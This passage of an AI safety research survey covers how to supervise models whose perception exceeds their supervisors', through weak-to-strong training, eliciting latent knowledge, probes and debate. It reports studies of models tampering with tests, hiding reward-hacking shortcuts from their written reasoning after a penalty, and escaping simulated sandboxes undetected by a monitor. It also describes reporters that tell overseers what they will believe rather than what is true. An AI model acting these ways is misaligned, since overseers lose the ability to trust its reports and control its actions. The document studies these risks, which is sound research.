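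A student model could likewise learn from its supervisor's feedback to say only what the image supports, or to say only what the supervisor can confirm. As long as the supervisor can settle every claim in the training data, both habits produce the same answers and get the same scores, so more data of that kind doesn't favor either.

The difference appears when a parking meter shows a price that the student can read and the supervisor can't. A student with the first habit reports the price, and one with the second leaves it out. Worse, a student could learn that this supervisor accepts plausible prices, and may then make one up.

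### From easy questions to hard ones

Most tests of whether this training carries over use hard questions as a stand-in for claims supervisors cannot check. Researchers train a model on easy questions, which people can label reliably, and test it on hard ones.

Early results with language models were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models easy examples, hard examples or none, then compared their scores on hard questions. If a model scored 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples would have recovered 80% of the gain. On four sets of science, maths and trivia questions, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain. Hase and colleagues suspect that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, but they also found signs that the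 effect weakens when the test questions are much harder than the examples.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried the same thing with the supervisor, a reward model. They trained it on competition maths problems from the three lower difficulty levels and had it score solutions to problems from all five. A 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right when the reward model helped choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem. A majority vote over 256 attempts got 43 to 46%, though some of the difference may come from the number of attempts.

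*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found much less transfer. The researchers ranked questions by how well thousands of language models had answered them, divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, and trained on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighboring levels. When the training and test levels were far apart, training sometimes left the model worse than before.

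Part of the disagreement is about what counts as hard. Hase and colleagues mostly used measures of difficulty for humans, such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that these are poor guides to difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one maths dataset and −0.08 in another. For superhuman perception, the human measures seem more relevant, because the claims at issue are hard for the supervisor to check but not necessarily hard for the student to get right. Kordi and colleagues' more pessimistic result applies when a detail is faint enough to be hard for the student too.

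The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate given answers. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models instead wrote their own solutions and learned from a teacher model's feedback on each word. Students trained on grade-school problems and students trained on very hard ones finished with average scores less than two points apart. However, the teacher gave feedback in both cases, and a mixture of difficulties generally worked better than either extreme.

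These experiments all used text. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced 17 visual tasks, including mazes and cut-up pictures to reassemble, along with programs that solve them. The researchers trained two vision-language models on the programs' solutions to easy versions and tested them on harder ones, with larger mazes or more pieces. On seven of the tasks, the models had similar success rates on the easy versions (0.59 and 0.64), but the newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, succeeded on the hard versions nearly twice as often as Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

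Both models had the same training data, so how far the training carried over depended heavily on the model's existing abilities. It may well carry over further in the much stronger models of late 2026. The experiment is still quite different from the problem of superhuman perception. The programs' solutions were correct, so the supervision wasn't weak, and the harder tasks were bigger but didn't require seeing details that a person couldn't.

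Transfer may also be harder with images than with text. In *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning*, Park, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read out 5 to 10 consecutive cells of a table, then tested it on 25 to 30. It got 80% right when the tables were text and 20% when they were images. Teaching it to convert the image into text before answering narrowed the gap.

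On three harder tasks, training on simple examples alone never produced more than 25% accuracy on the hard versions. Adding hard examples in text form, while keeping the training images simple, raised accuracy on hard images to 64%, 92% and 35%. Text examples could help when a supervisor can't check a claim because the reasoning is too long, since somebody may be able to supply the same reasoning in text, but not when the claim depends on a detail that nobody can transcribe.

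### When the supervisor faces unfamiliar images

Supervisors also make more mistakes on unfamiliar material, and ordinary weak-to-strong training can then fail. In 2025, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* used AlexNet, trained on normal ImageNet photographs, to label corrupted ones for training the stronger DINO. On 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, DINO ended up less accurate than AlexNet.

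The paper's remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors, usually copies of the same network trained from different random starting points. The student first learns only from images that all the supervisors agree on. It then learns from every image, while the training procedure adjusts how much weight each supervisor's labels get. In most cases the most accurate supervisor ended up with the most weight, even though the procedure had no true labels.

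| Images (% correct) | Supervisor | Student, one supervisor | Student, three supervisors averaged | Student, RAVEN with three | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, nothing unfamiliar | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

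On unfamiliar images, RAVEN was 1.5 to 3.4 points more accurate than simple averaging. It recovered only about a tenth to a fifth of the gap between the supervisor and true labels, compared with two thirds on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The 55% improvement that the paper reports on unfamiliar images is the relative increase in the share of this gap recovered.

RAVEN's first step could backfire on Mayo Clinic's pancreatic scans, because the student would begin with the scans that every radiologist had wrongly read as normal.

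Another approach tries to pass on what a weak model has learned without passing on its limits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a student model that scored 56.7% on a maths competition and a smaller teacher that scored 51.3%. Training the student to imitate the teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%. They then compared the teacher with its own earlier version, from before it trained on problems with checkable answers. They rewarded each word the student might write according to how much more likely that training had made the teacher to write it. The student's score rose to 63.1%.

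In principle, developers could train a small vision-language model on claims they can check, then transfer only the change that training produced to a larger model. But if the small model had learned to make only claims its supervisor could confirm, the larger model might do the same.

### How a true detail can lose

A labeler that rejects whatever it can't make out creates a more specific danger. Its mistakes about fine detail always count against the more detailed answer, so they don't average out over many pairs the way the labeler's mistakes mostly did in the earlier claim-counting calculation.

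Suppose two answers describe the same street photograph and everything in both is true. Both make the same six plain claims, such as that there is a red car, and the labeler always accepts these. The plainer answer adds one fine detail, and the other adds four, including the price on a parking meter and the number on a distant bus. The labeler can't see any of these details and independently rejects each one half the time.

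Let $X$ be the number of rejections in the plainer answer and $Y$ the number in the detailed one. The detailed answer wins only if the labeler accepts all four of its details and rejects the plainer answer's one:

$$
P(Y<X) = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{16} = \tfrac1{32}, \qquad P(Y=X) = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{16} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac4{16} = \tfrac5{32}, \qquad P(Y>X) = \tfrac{26}{32}
$$

After the developers discard ties, the detailed answer loses 26 pairs out of 27, or about 96%.

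A detailed answer with no mistakes can even lose to a wrong one. If the plainer answer's fine detail is replaced with an invented dog, which the labeler catches 70% of the time, the detailed answer still loses about 95% of the pairs that aren't ties. Training on such pairs makes the student less likely to mention the price on the meter, even if it can read the price accurately.

A bonus for detail does not fix this if the labeler rejects half of all fine details, whether true or invented. Each detail then loses the student half a point on average. If the bonus is smaller than that, the student scores best by leaving fine details out. If it is larger, the student scores best by adding as many as it can, true or not. If the labeler instead rejected 60% of invented details and 50% of true ones, a bonus between 0.5 and 0.6 points would favor the true ones, but that range is narrow and the developers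 would need to know both rates to find it.

Letting the labeler answer "can't tell", and leaving those claims out of the score, would end the penalty for true details the labeler can't check, but also for invented ones.

### Do models leave out more after training?

RLAIF-V's trained model does leave out real objects, although it is much less clear that the labeler's poor perception is the reason. Lee found that the model named fewer of the objects in a photograph after training, though its captions were no shorter. On a second set of photographs, Lee looked at the kinds of object that only the untrained model's captions named. Just 38.5% of these were really there, so most of what the trained model left out was wrong.

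Lee counted everyday objects, such as handbags and motorcycles, which a labeler can usually see. This weakens the idea that models leave objects out because the labeler can't see them. Another model in the study, CHAIR-DPO, weakens it further. Its training used a score based on lists of what each photograph contains, yet it mentioned only 65.1% of the objects present, even fewer than RLAIF-V's student. Penalizing invented objects but not omissions seems to be enough to make a model say less.

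Even without feedback training, less hallucination can come with less complete descriptions. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods designed to reduce hallucination while a model is answering. The methods that succeeded also lowered the share of objects mentioned, the coverage of the picture or the level of detail.

The form of the feedback matters, however. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored image descriptions written by a 32-billion-parameter student model. When it gave each description a single score out of ten, hallucinations fell quickly, but the descriptions became much shorter and left out more of the important facts. *ClaimDiff-RL* then had Gemini compare each description with a reference description, check every difference against the image, and count omissions as errors. One version of this reward kept omissions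 low, and another reduced hallucinations steadily without a large rise in omissions.

This remedy protects a detail only if a person or another model has also detected it. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference descriptions and judged the differences, so a detail that only the student could see would not be in the reference. If the student mentioned it, the judge would have to assess a detail it couldn't see. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) describes a similar problem in evaluation, where a true detail missing from the reference is hard to distinguish from an invented one.

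Some evidence suggests that false rejections are rare in ordinary use. For *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), two volunteers reviewed 150 sentences that an automatic check had marked as contradicting the image, and found that 139 did, 3 were correct and 8 were ambiguous. But this audit measures the share of rejected sentences that were wrong, and the danger depends on the share of true fine details that get rejected. If few sentences contain such details, a labeler could reject half of those details and still do well in the audit. The volunteers also couldn't have confirmed a detail too fine for them to see.

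Models clearly say less after training against hallucination, and one-sided scoring explains at least part of that. To find out how much a labeler's blindness adds, researchers would have to vary only what the labeler can see.

### Sandwiching

To test whether supervision works when the supervisors can't check the answers, researchers need someone else who can. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to run such a test in 2021, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who then grade the answers. If the answers are poor, the researchers change the method and try again.

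Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simple version in 2022. People answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat model that often made mistakes. Some were exam questions on specialised subjects. Others were about a 5,000-word story that people couldn't finish reading in the five minutes allowed. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

| Correct answers (%) | Exam questions | Story questions |
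|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| The model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. On the exam questions, they found it useful to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, which is close to how RLAIF-V checks claims.

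Bowman and colleagues started with five people on each task and dropped one from each because that person did better alone than the model did. The participants also learned the right answer after every question, which supervisors of a superhuman system wouldn't. Even when the weighted vote reached the highest confidence on the scale, it was wrong on 19% of exam questions and 12% of story questions.

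The participants talked to the model but didn't train it, so the experiment can't show which habits a student would learn from supervisors like them. Researchers could still adapt its design to images.

### A test with reduced images

An experiment on perception can limit supervisors by giving them smaller pictures, instead of choosing supervisors who lack expertise. For example, developers could shrink copies of street photographs from 2,000 pixels wide to 250. A student model describes the full photograph, a supervisor judges each claim using only the small copy, and the developers train the student on those judgements. People who can see the full photographs then act as the experts and score the student on details such as the price on a meter.

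A detail belongs in the test only if the supervisor can read it in the full photograph but does no better than guessing with the small copy. The student should also be able to read the detail before training, which researchers can check by asking about it directly. Otherwise, they might attribute errors to a bad habit when the student simply can't make out the detail.

They would compare the trained student with its untrained version and with students trained under other conditions.

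| Condition | Supervisor sees | Student sees | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Small copy | Full photograph | |
| Full supervision | Full photograph | Full photograph | Changes due to the scoring rule, which would happen even with a sharp-eyed supervisor |
| No picture | Blank image | Full photograph | Changes due to the supervisor's sense of what is plausible |
| Shared blur | Small copy | Small copy | How many fine details a student can guess without seeing them |
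| Freedom to abstain | Small copy, with "can't tell" allowed | Full photograph | Whether leaving unclear claims out of the score protects true details, and whether it encourages invented ones |

The result depends on how many fine details the student mentions and on how many of those are right.

| Fine details mentioned | Share that are right | What the student probably learned |
|---|---|---|
| As many or more | Higher | To say what the image supports |
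| Fewer | The same or higher | To leave out what the supervisor can't confirm |
| As many or more | Lower | To invent details where the supervisor can't look |
| As many | The same | Nothing that affects fine details |

A fall in the number of details is ambiguous, because a student that had become more careful would also leave out the ones it was unsure of. Researchers could ask the trained student about each detail it left out. If it answers correctly and confidently, it can still detect the detail but has stopped reporting it. If it can no longer do so, the training has also damaged its perception. If full supervision causes the same fall, the scoring rule is the cause.

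The test wouldn't have to be large. About 390 details per condition would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of details mentioned, though they would need somewhat more if several details came from the same photograph. They could also have the supervisor write the labels itself, then count how often the student repeats the supervisor's misreadings, as Burns and colleagues did with wrong answers in language tasks.

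A brief search found no study that ran this test, though one may exist. *Pixel Distillation* (2021) does the reverse, training a student that sees low-resolution images to approximate what a network extracts from high-resolution ones.

A good result would be encouraging but might not extend to superhuman perception. The student has probably learned from many captions in which people mention prices and bus numbers, but it has no examples of anyone reporting a pattern in a pancreas that no radiologist has ever described. A small copy also reproduces only the case where a supervisor can't make out a detail, whereas radiologists may see a detail and still be unable to interpret it.

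## Would a model report what only it can perceive?

If a student model can read the price on a distant parking meter, that price is part of its latent knowledge, even if the student never mentions it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how developers could train a model to report knowledge that they cannot check. The problem is now known by the report's title.

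### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system controls the building's machinery, and the owner watches the room through a camera. The system includes a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera would show next. The system searches many action sequences and carries out the one with the forecast footage that people would like best.

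Some sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow, and a few might look good for the wrong reason. For example, the machinery might let a robber swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow have accounted for the tampering. If the owner could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still there?", she could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. Extra cameras would help too, but Christiano and colleagues don't want her safety to depend on installing sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

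They therefore imagine adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. The owner can train it only on questions she can answer herself. For example, she might let a weak AI system run the vault for a while, because its attempts at tampering would be obvious. This training could produce a direct translator, which gives the answer that the predictor represents as true, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions and gives that answer.

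| What happens | What the camera shows | Owner's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and tampers with the camera | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The owner can give reliable feedback when nobody touches the diamond and when a robber takes it in plain view. The reporters give the same answers in both cases, so they get the same score no matter how many such examples she adds. They differ only in the tampering case, where she would mark the wrong answer as correct. Training on a few examples of tampering would push the reporter toward simulating her.

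### Image descriptions that would satisfy both reporters

A student trained on AI feedback could become either kind of reporter, and both would stop mentioning an invented dog once the labeler rejected it. RLAIF-V's success therefore provides almost no evidence that a student would report something only it could perceive.

Photographs lack one of the vault's dangers, because a model that describes a picture can't change what is in it. OpenAI's robot could change what the camera showed, and it in effect fooled the sensor when it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera.

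A model's concepts are harder to match to human ones in medical imaging than in the diamond example. The vault's predictor might track what is at every point in space, but a simple lookup would convert that into the owner's terms, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". REDMOD's 40 texture measurements have no everyday equivalents, so a direct translator would have to turn them into something a doctor can understand, such as "this patient probably has early cancer". Christiano and colleagues call this matching ontology identification and consider it a crucial part of the problem.

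The owner of the vault also knows what to ask, but ophthalmologists had no reason to ask about a patient's sex when looking at a retinal photograph. An honest reporter that only answers questions wouldn't have mentioned it.

### Proposals and counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tests ideas by playing a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation only has to be possible. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals, received 197 and awarded $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* sorts most of the proposals into families.

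| Proposal | Why it might favor a direct translator | How a dishonest reporter could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same | It picks at random among the situations that fit the footage |
| Penalize a reporter that another model could use to predict people | A simulator must contain a model of how people think | It scrambles its workings so that no other model can reuse them |
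| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | True answers carry useful information | It hides a code in its wording, or in answers that nobody can check |
| Penalize sudden changes of answer when the situation barely changes | A simulator's answer flips when the evidence drops out of sight | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning |
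| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | A translator needs the causes, while a simulator needs the footage | It sometimes takes less information to work out what a person will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Compression might throw away what a simulator needs | The compressor does the simulating and passes on the result |

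Perhaps the most intuitive idea is to penalize sudden changes in a model's answers. In one example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond still in it. He does this faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames and the owner notices nothing. The ninth and tenth thefts are nearly identical, so a direct translator would describe them the same way, while a human simulator would switch from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". Penalizing such jumps would catch the simulator if developers could tell from the predictor's internal state that the two thefts were nearly alike, but ARC objects that they may not be able to.

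None of these counterexamples shows that a proposal would fail in practice. ARC isn't sure that a compressor could do the simulating efficiently. Several also assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating honestly, which probably depends on the subject. For photographs, honest reporting seems simpler, since to simulate a labeler the student would also have to learn which details the labeler can't make out. For a hidden tumour, which no radiologist has ever described, simulation may well be simpler.

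### A proof that correct feedback isn't enough

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would be much closer to solving the problem, or would at least understand why it is hard. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues gave a proof that explains part of the difficulty.

They begin by separating truth from honesty. A truthful answer is one that is correct, and an honest answer is the model's own best guess. If the model observes $o$ and has to give the value of $Y$, the answer $y$ is honest when

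$$
\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat y
$$

where $\Pr_A$ is the probability according to the model's own picture of the world. A model that thinks a patient is 60% likely to be healthy is honest if it answers "healthy", even if the patient has cancer. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a capable enough model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a sensible way to train for honesty.

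Whoever marks the answers may not know the truth. In one of their examples, a drone carries a laser scanner and sends its operator everything the scanner records. The operator can't interpret the resulting cloud of points, but the drone can use it to work out the shapes of nearby objects. The drone and its operator have the same data, as do a radiologist and a cancer detector.

To see how this affects training, suppose that of 1,000 patients, 900 have a healthy pancreas, 60 have a tumour that radiologists can see on a scan, and 40 have a tumour that they can't. Suppose also that a model can tell all three groups apart.

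| Labels that developers train on | Labels an honest model matches | Labels a simulator of the radiologists matches |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' readings of all 1,000 scans | 960 | 1,000 |
| Radiologists' readings without the 40 hidden tumours | 960 of 960 | 960 of 960 |
| Later diagnoses for all 1,000 patients | 1,000 | 960 |

If developers use the radiologists' readings of every scan, the model loses 40 points by being honest. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this for robustly capable models, meaning ones that get the best possible score under any change of circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model could learn to predict, every robustly capable model will simulate the evaluator.

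Their main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, like the radiologists when developers leave out the 40 hidden tumours. If the training method does not favor some robustly capable models over others, it may produce the simulator. Later diagnoses favor the honest model over the simulator, but only for patients whose files include a later diagnosis.

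The theorem shows only that this is possible, not how likely it is. In practice, training starts from a pretrained model and produces some habits more easily than others. Real student models also fall well short of robust capability, which can help, as it did when DINO failed to copy all of AlexNet's mistakes.

The proof also assumes that people and the model share concepts, that each question refers clearly to one of those concepts, and that the evaluator reasons from a correct picture of the world. These assumptions make honest reporting easier to achieve, so dropping them wouldn't help training that is based only on behaviour. The proof doesn't cover methods that give feedback on a model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest trying.

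### Checks that a system can fool

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) created an experimental version of the vault scenario in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements to make a failed task look successful. For example, a model that writes code might alter the tests so that they pass.

In their version, the vault is a list in a short computer program, and the diamond is an item on the list. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three checks then test whether the list has an item as shiny as a diamond, whether it has one as hard as a diamond, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in the printed contents. In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, and the protector's code has already rigged the other two checks, so all three pass even though the diamond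 is gone.

The training data has 5,000 trusted examples, built only from actions that can't fool the checks, and 20,000 untrusted ones without true labels. In the untrusted set, all three checks pass in half of the examples, and the diamond is missing from a fifth of those. Roger and colleagues start with a model that predicts the checks accurately and try to turn it into a detector of the diamond. They score the detector by its AUC, which here is the probability that it ranks a case with a real diamond above one where the checks were fooled. A detector that learned only to predict whether the checks pass would score about 0.5.

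When they trained the model on the true labels, it learned the task easily, so the information was available to it. Without those labels, their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets they built, but left plenty of room for improvement.

The other datasets are further from a real sensor. In one, GPT-4 generated stories about an AI system that has a profit target and sometimes forges a bank's website instead of making money. GPT-4 also generated the labels for what three audits would find and whether the money was really there, so the ground truth is one model's output about a story. All four datasets are text, and Roger and colleagues built the tampering in by hand instead of training a system that might discover it. Three years later, Friedl and colleagues still list benchmarks of this kind among the work they want to see.

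### What vision-language models see and don't say

For images, researchers have looked more directly at what a model represents, usually with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's internal numbers. To find out whether an image encoder registers that two circles overlap, they run it on many pictures of circles, record its internal numbers, and train the probe to tell overlapping pairs from separate ones. If the probe does well on new pictures but the model's own answers are poor, the model took in the information but didn't report it.

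*Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports this pattern for overlapping circles and for a line-chart task. In the open models it tested, probes could recover the answer from both the image encoder and the interface that passes the encoder's output to the language model, but the language model failed to state it. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) made similar comparisons at three points, including the language model's output.

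A later paper, *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), estimated how often this happens. It took questions that models had answered wrongly about an object's colour, material or shape, and tested whether a probe could find the right object and attribute inside the model. It estimated that the evidence was there in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% to allow for the probes' own mistakes. If these estimates are right, most of the errors came from poor use of visual information that the model had already encoded.

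In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced how information moves through three models on twelve benchmarks. Probes could read the evidence for the correct answer in the middle layers, but that evidence had little effect on the output until the last layers. They also blurred the pictures step by step, and a substantial share of answers stayed the same throughout and were still marked correct. Those answers can't have depended much on the details the questions were supposed to test.

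A model can also represent the picture correctly but still follow text that contradicts it. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), models did worse when a picture came with a contradictory caption, yet probes recovered both what the picture showed and what the caption claimed. Something similar may happen in the AI judges that could identify a detail when asked about it but ignored it when scoring an answer.

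*Latent-Lens* (Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris, 2026) suggests that a short answer can leave out a lot. In the study, a very small vision-language model passed information about a picture to a text-only model, either as words or as internal numbers. On questions about computer-generated scenes, the text-only model got 81.0% right with the numbers and 58.3% with the words, but the messages in words averaged just one word. Asking for a sentence or two of relevant evidence raised accuracy to 69.5%, which closed about half of the gap. The version that passed numbers also had about five times as many trainable parameters, which may account for some of the rest.

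### Why a working probe doesn't prove honesty

A probe learns from examples with known answers, so it has the same problem as the reporter. If researchers train a probe for cancer on radiologists' readings, it may learn to detect cancer or to predict what a radiologist would write. Scans that radiologists read correctly can't show which it learned.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. A good enough program could extract the price on the parking meter from the pixels of the photograph, even if the model never read the price. The results also depend on the probe's design. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes work in which a probe that first selected the relevant parts of a picture could tell which colour went with which shape, while one that averaged over the whole picture did badly when the scene was cluttered.

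Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing that information and seeing whether the answer changes. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, found a pattern of internal numbers that marks an object as relevant to the question. In one example, they asked a model how many green shapes a picture contained, added the pattern to the model's representation of a blue cross, and got the answer 2 instead of 1. Such changes flipped about 60% of correct answers on counting and nearly all of them on two other tasks. This is good evidence that the model uses the pattern, but it doesn't show that the model would answer honestly when nobody can check the answer.

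A gap between a probe and a model's answers doesn't prove concealment either. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that a model's outputs may lean toward certain answers, in which case recalibrating them closes the gap. Lee found a similar effect on POPE. Veikherman and colleagues' questions also had answers that anyone could check, so a human simulator would have tried to get them right. The errors on those questions look like a failure to use information, and they don't show whether a model would hold back a correct finding because its supervisor would reject it.

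Probes could still be useful in the experiment with reduced images. Researchers could train a probe to read meter prices from the student's internal activations, with labels taken from the full-size photographs. They could then run it before and after the student learns from a supervisor that sees blurred images. If the probe still recovers the prices after the student has stopped giving them, the training has changed what the student reports and left its perception intact.

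### Reasoning that models don't write down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read it. This has helped people supervise reasoning in a way that probes don't, but two findings from late 2026 suggest that the written reasoning is becoming less dependable.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning a good score without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by its vocabulary, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without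 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A supervisor who relied on the 61% would have thought the problem was going away.

This was one small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change. The penalty resembles a labeler that rejects true details it can't see, since both push a model to change its output without changing the information it has.

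The other finding, from the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is that several of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), states that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most.

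Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI instructed the models to omit the content, so its test doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six.

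Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that this ability improves when pretraining makes models better at predicting text. Developers are already trying to improve text prediction.

When a model solves a problem without writing out its steps, supervising its reasoning becomes more like supervising perception. A vision-language model can recognize a kettle in its internal layers, before it writes the first word of its answer, which leaves no written steps for a supervisor to read. A model that solves a problem this way isn't being dishonest, and a supervisor can still check its answer if the problem has a quick test.

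## Can debate help a judge who cannot see the image?

A jury decides what happened on a street it never saw from the testimony of people who were there. If two witnesses contradict each other, each has a reason to point out flaws in the other's story, and the jury may learn more from the argument than from either witness alone. Debate applies this idea to AI. Two models argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks a winner. In consultancy, a single model tries to convince the judge, who can ask it questions.

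A weakness of consultancy is that the consultant gives the judge a plausible explanation, and Cai and colleagues found that such explanations make AI judges accept more wrong answers. In a debate, an opponent has an incentive to attack the explanation.

### How an argument can stand in for sight

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate and tested it on images of handwritten digits, with a judge that saw almost none of the image. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small network trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. Neither program could lie about a pixel, but each could choose which ones to reveal.

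With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, even though a game counted as a loss if any of the nine false digits would have beaten the true one. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these games, the liar had to name its digit at the start. When it could change its claim during the game, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

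The debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink. This made it easy to pass a 5 off as an 8, because the honest debater couldn't show the blank space where an 8 would have a stroke.

In a second game, people debated whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal only one pixel. Suppose the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar says that it contains a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. They go on until they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals. One pixel is usually enough because anyone who lies about a colour risks being exposed. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

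They also describe a way to narrow down a dispute about a large total, such as a count of prime numbers. The method would work for pictures too. Suppose one model counts 14 chairs in a photograph of a hall and another counts 13. Each has to give its count for the left half and the right half. Because the totals differ, the counts must differ for at least one half, and the models divide that half again. After six divisions they are arguing about a sixty-fourth of the photograph, and the judge needs to look only at that part.

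These methods work only if the judge eventually sees something the debaters can't fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), debate's central assumption is that telling the truth is easier than lying, and it is an open question whether this holds for statements that are hard to fact-check.

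### A text-only judge and four models that can see

*Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) used a judge that sees none of the image, a text-only Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The debaters were four open vision-language models with 7 billion parameters each (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of Molmo). The questions came from MME, which asks yes/no questions about perception and simple reasoning; MathVista, which tests visual mathematics; and MMMU, which requires college-level knowledge.

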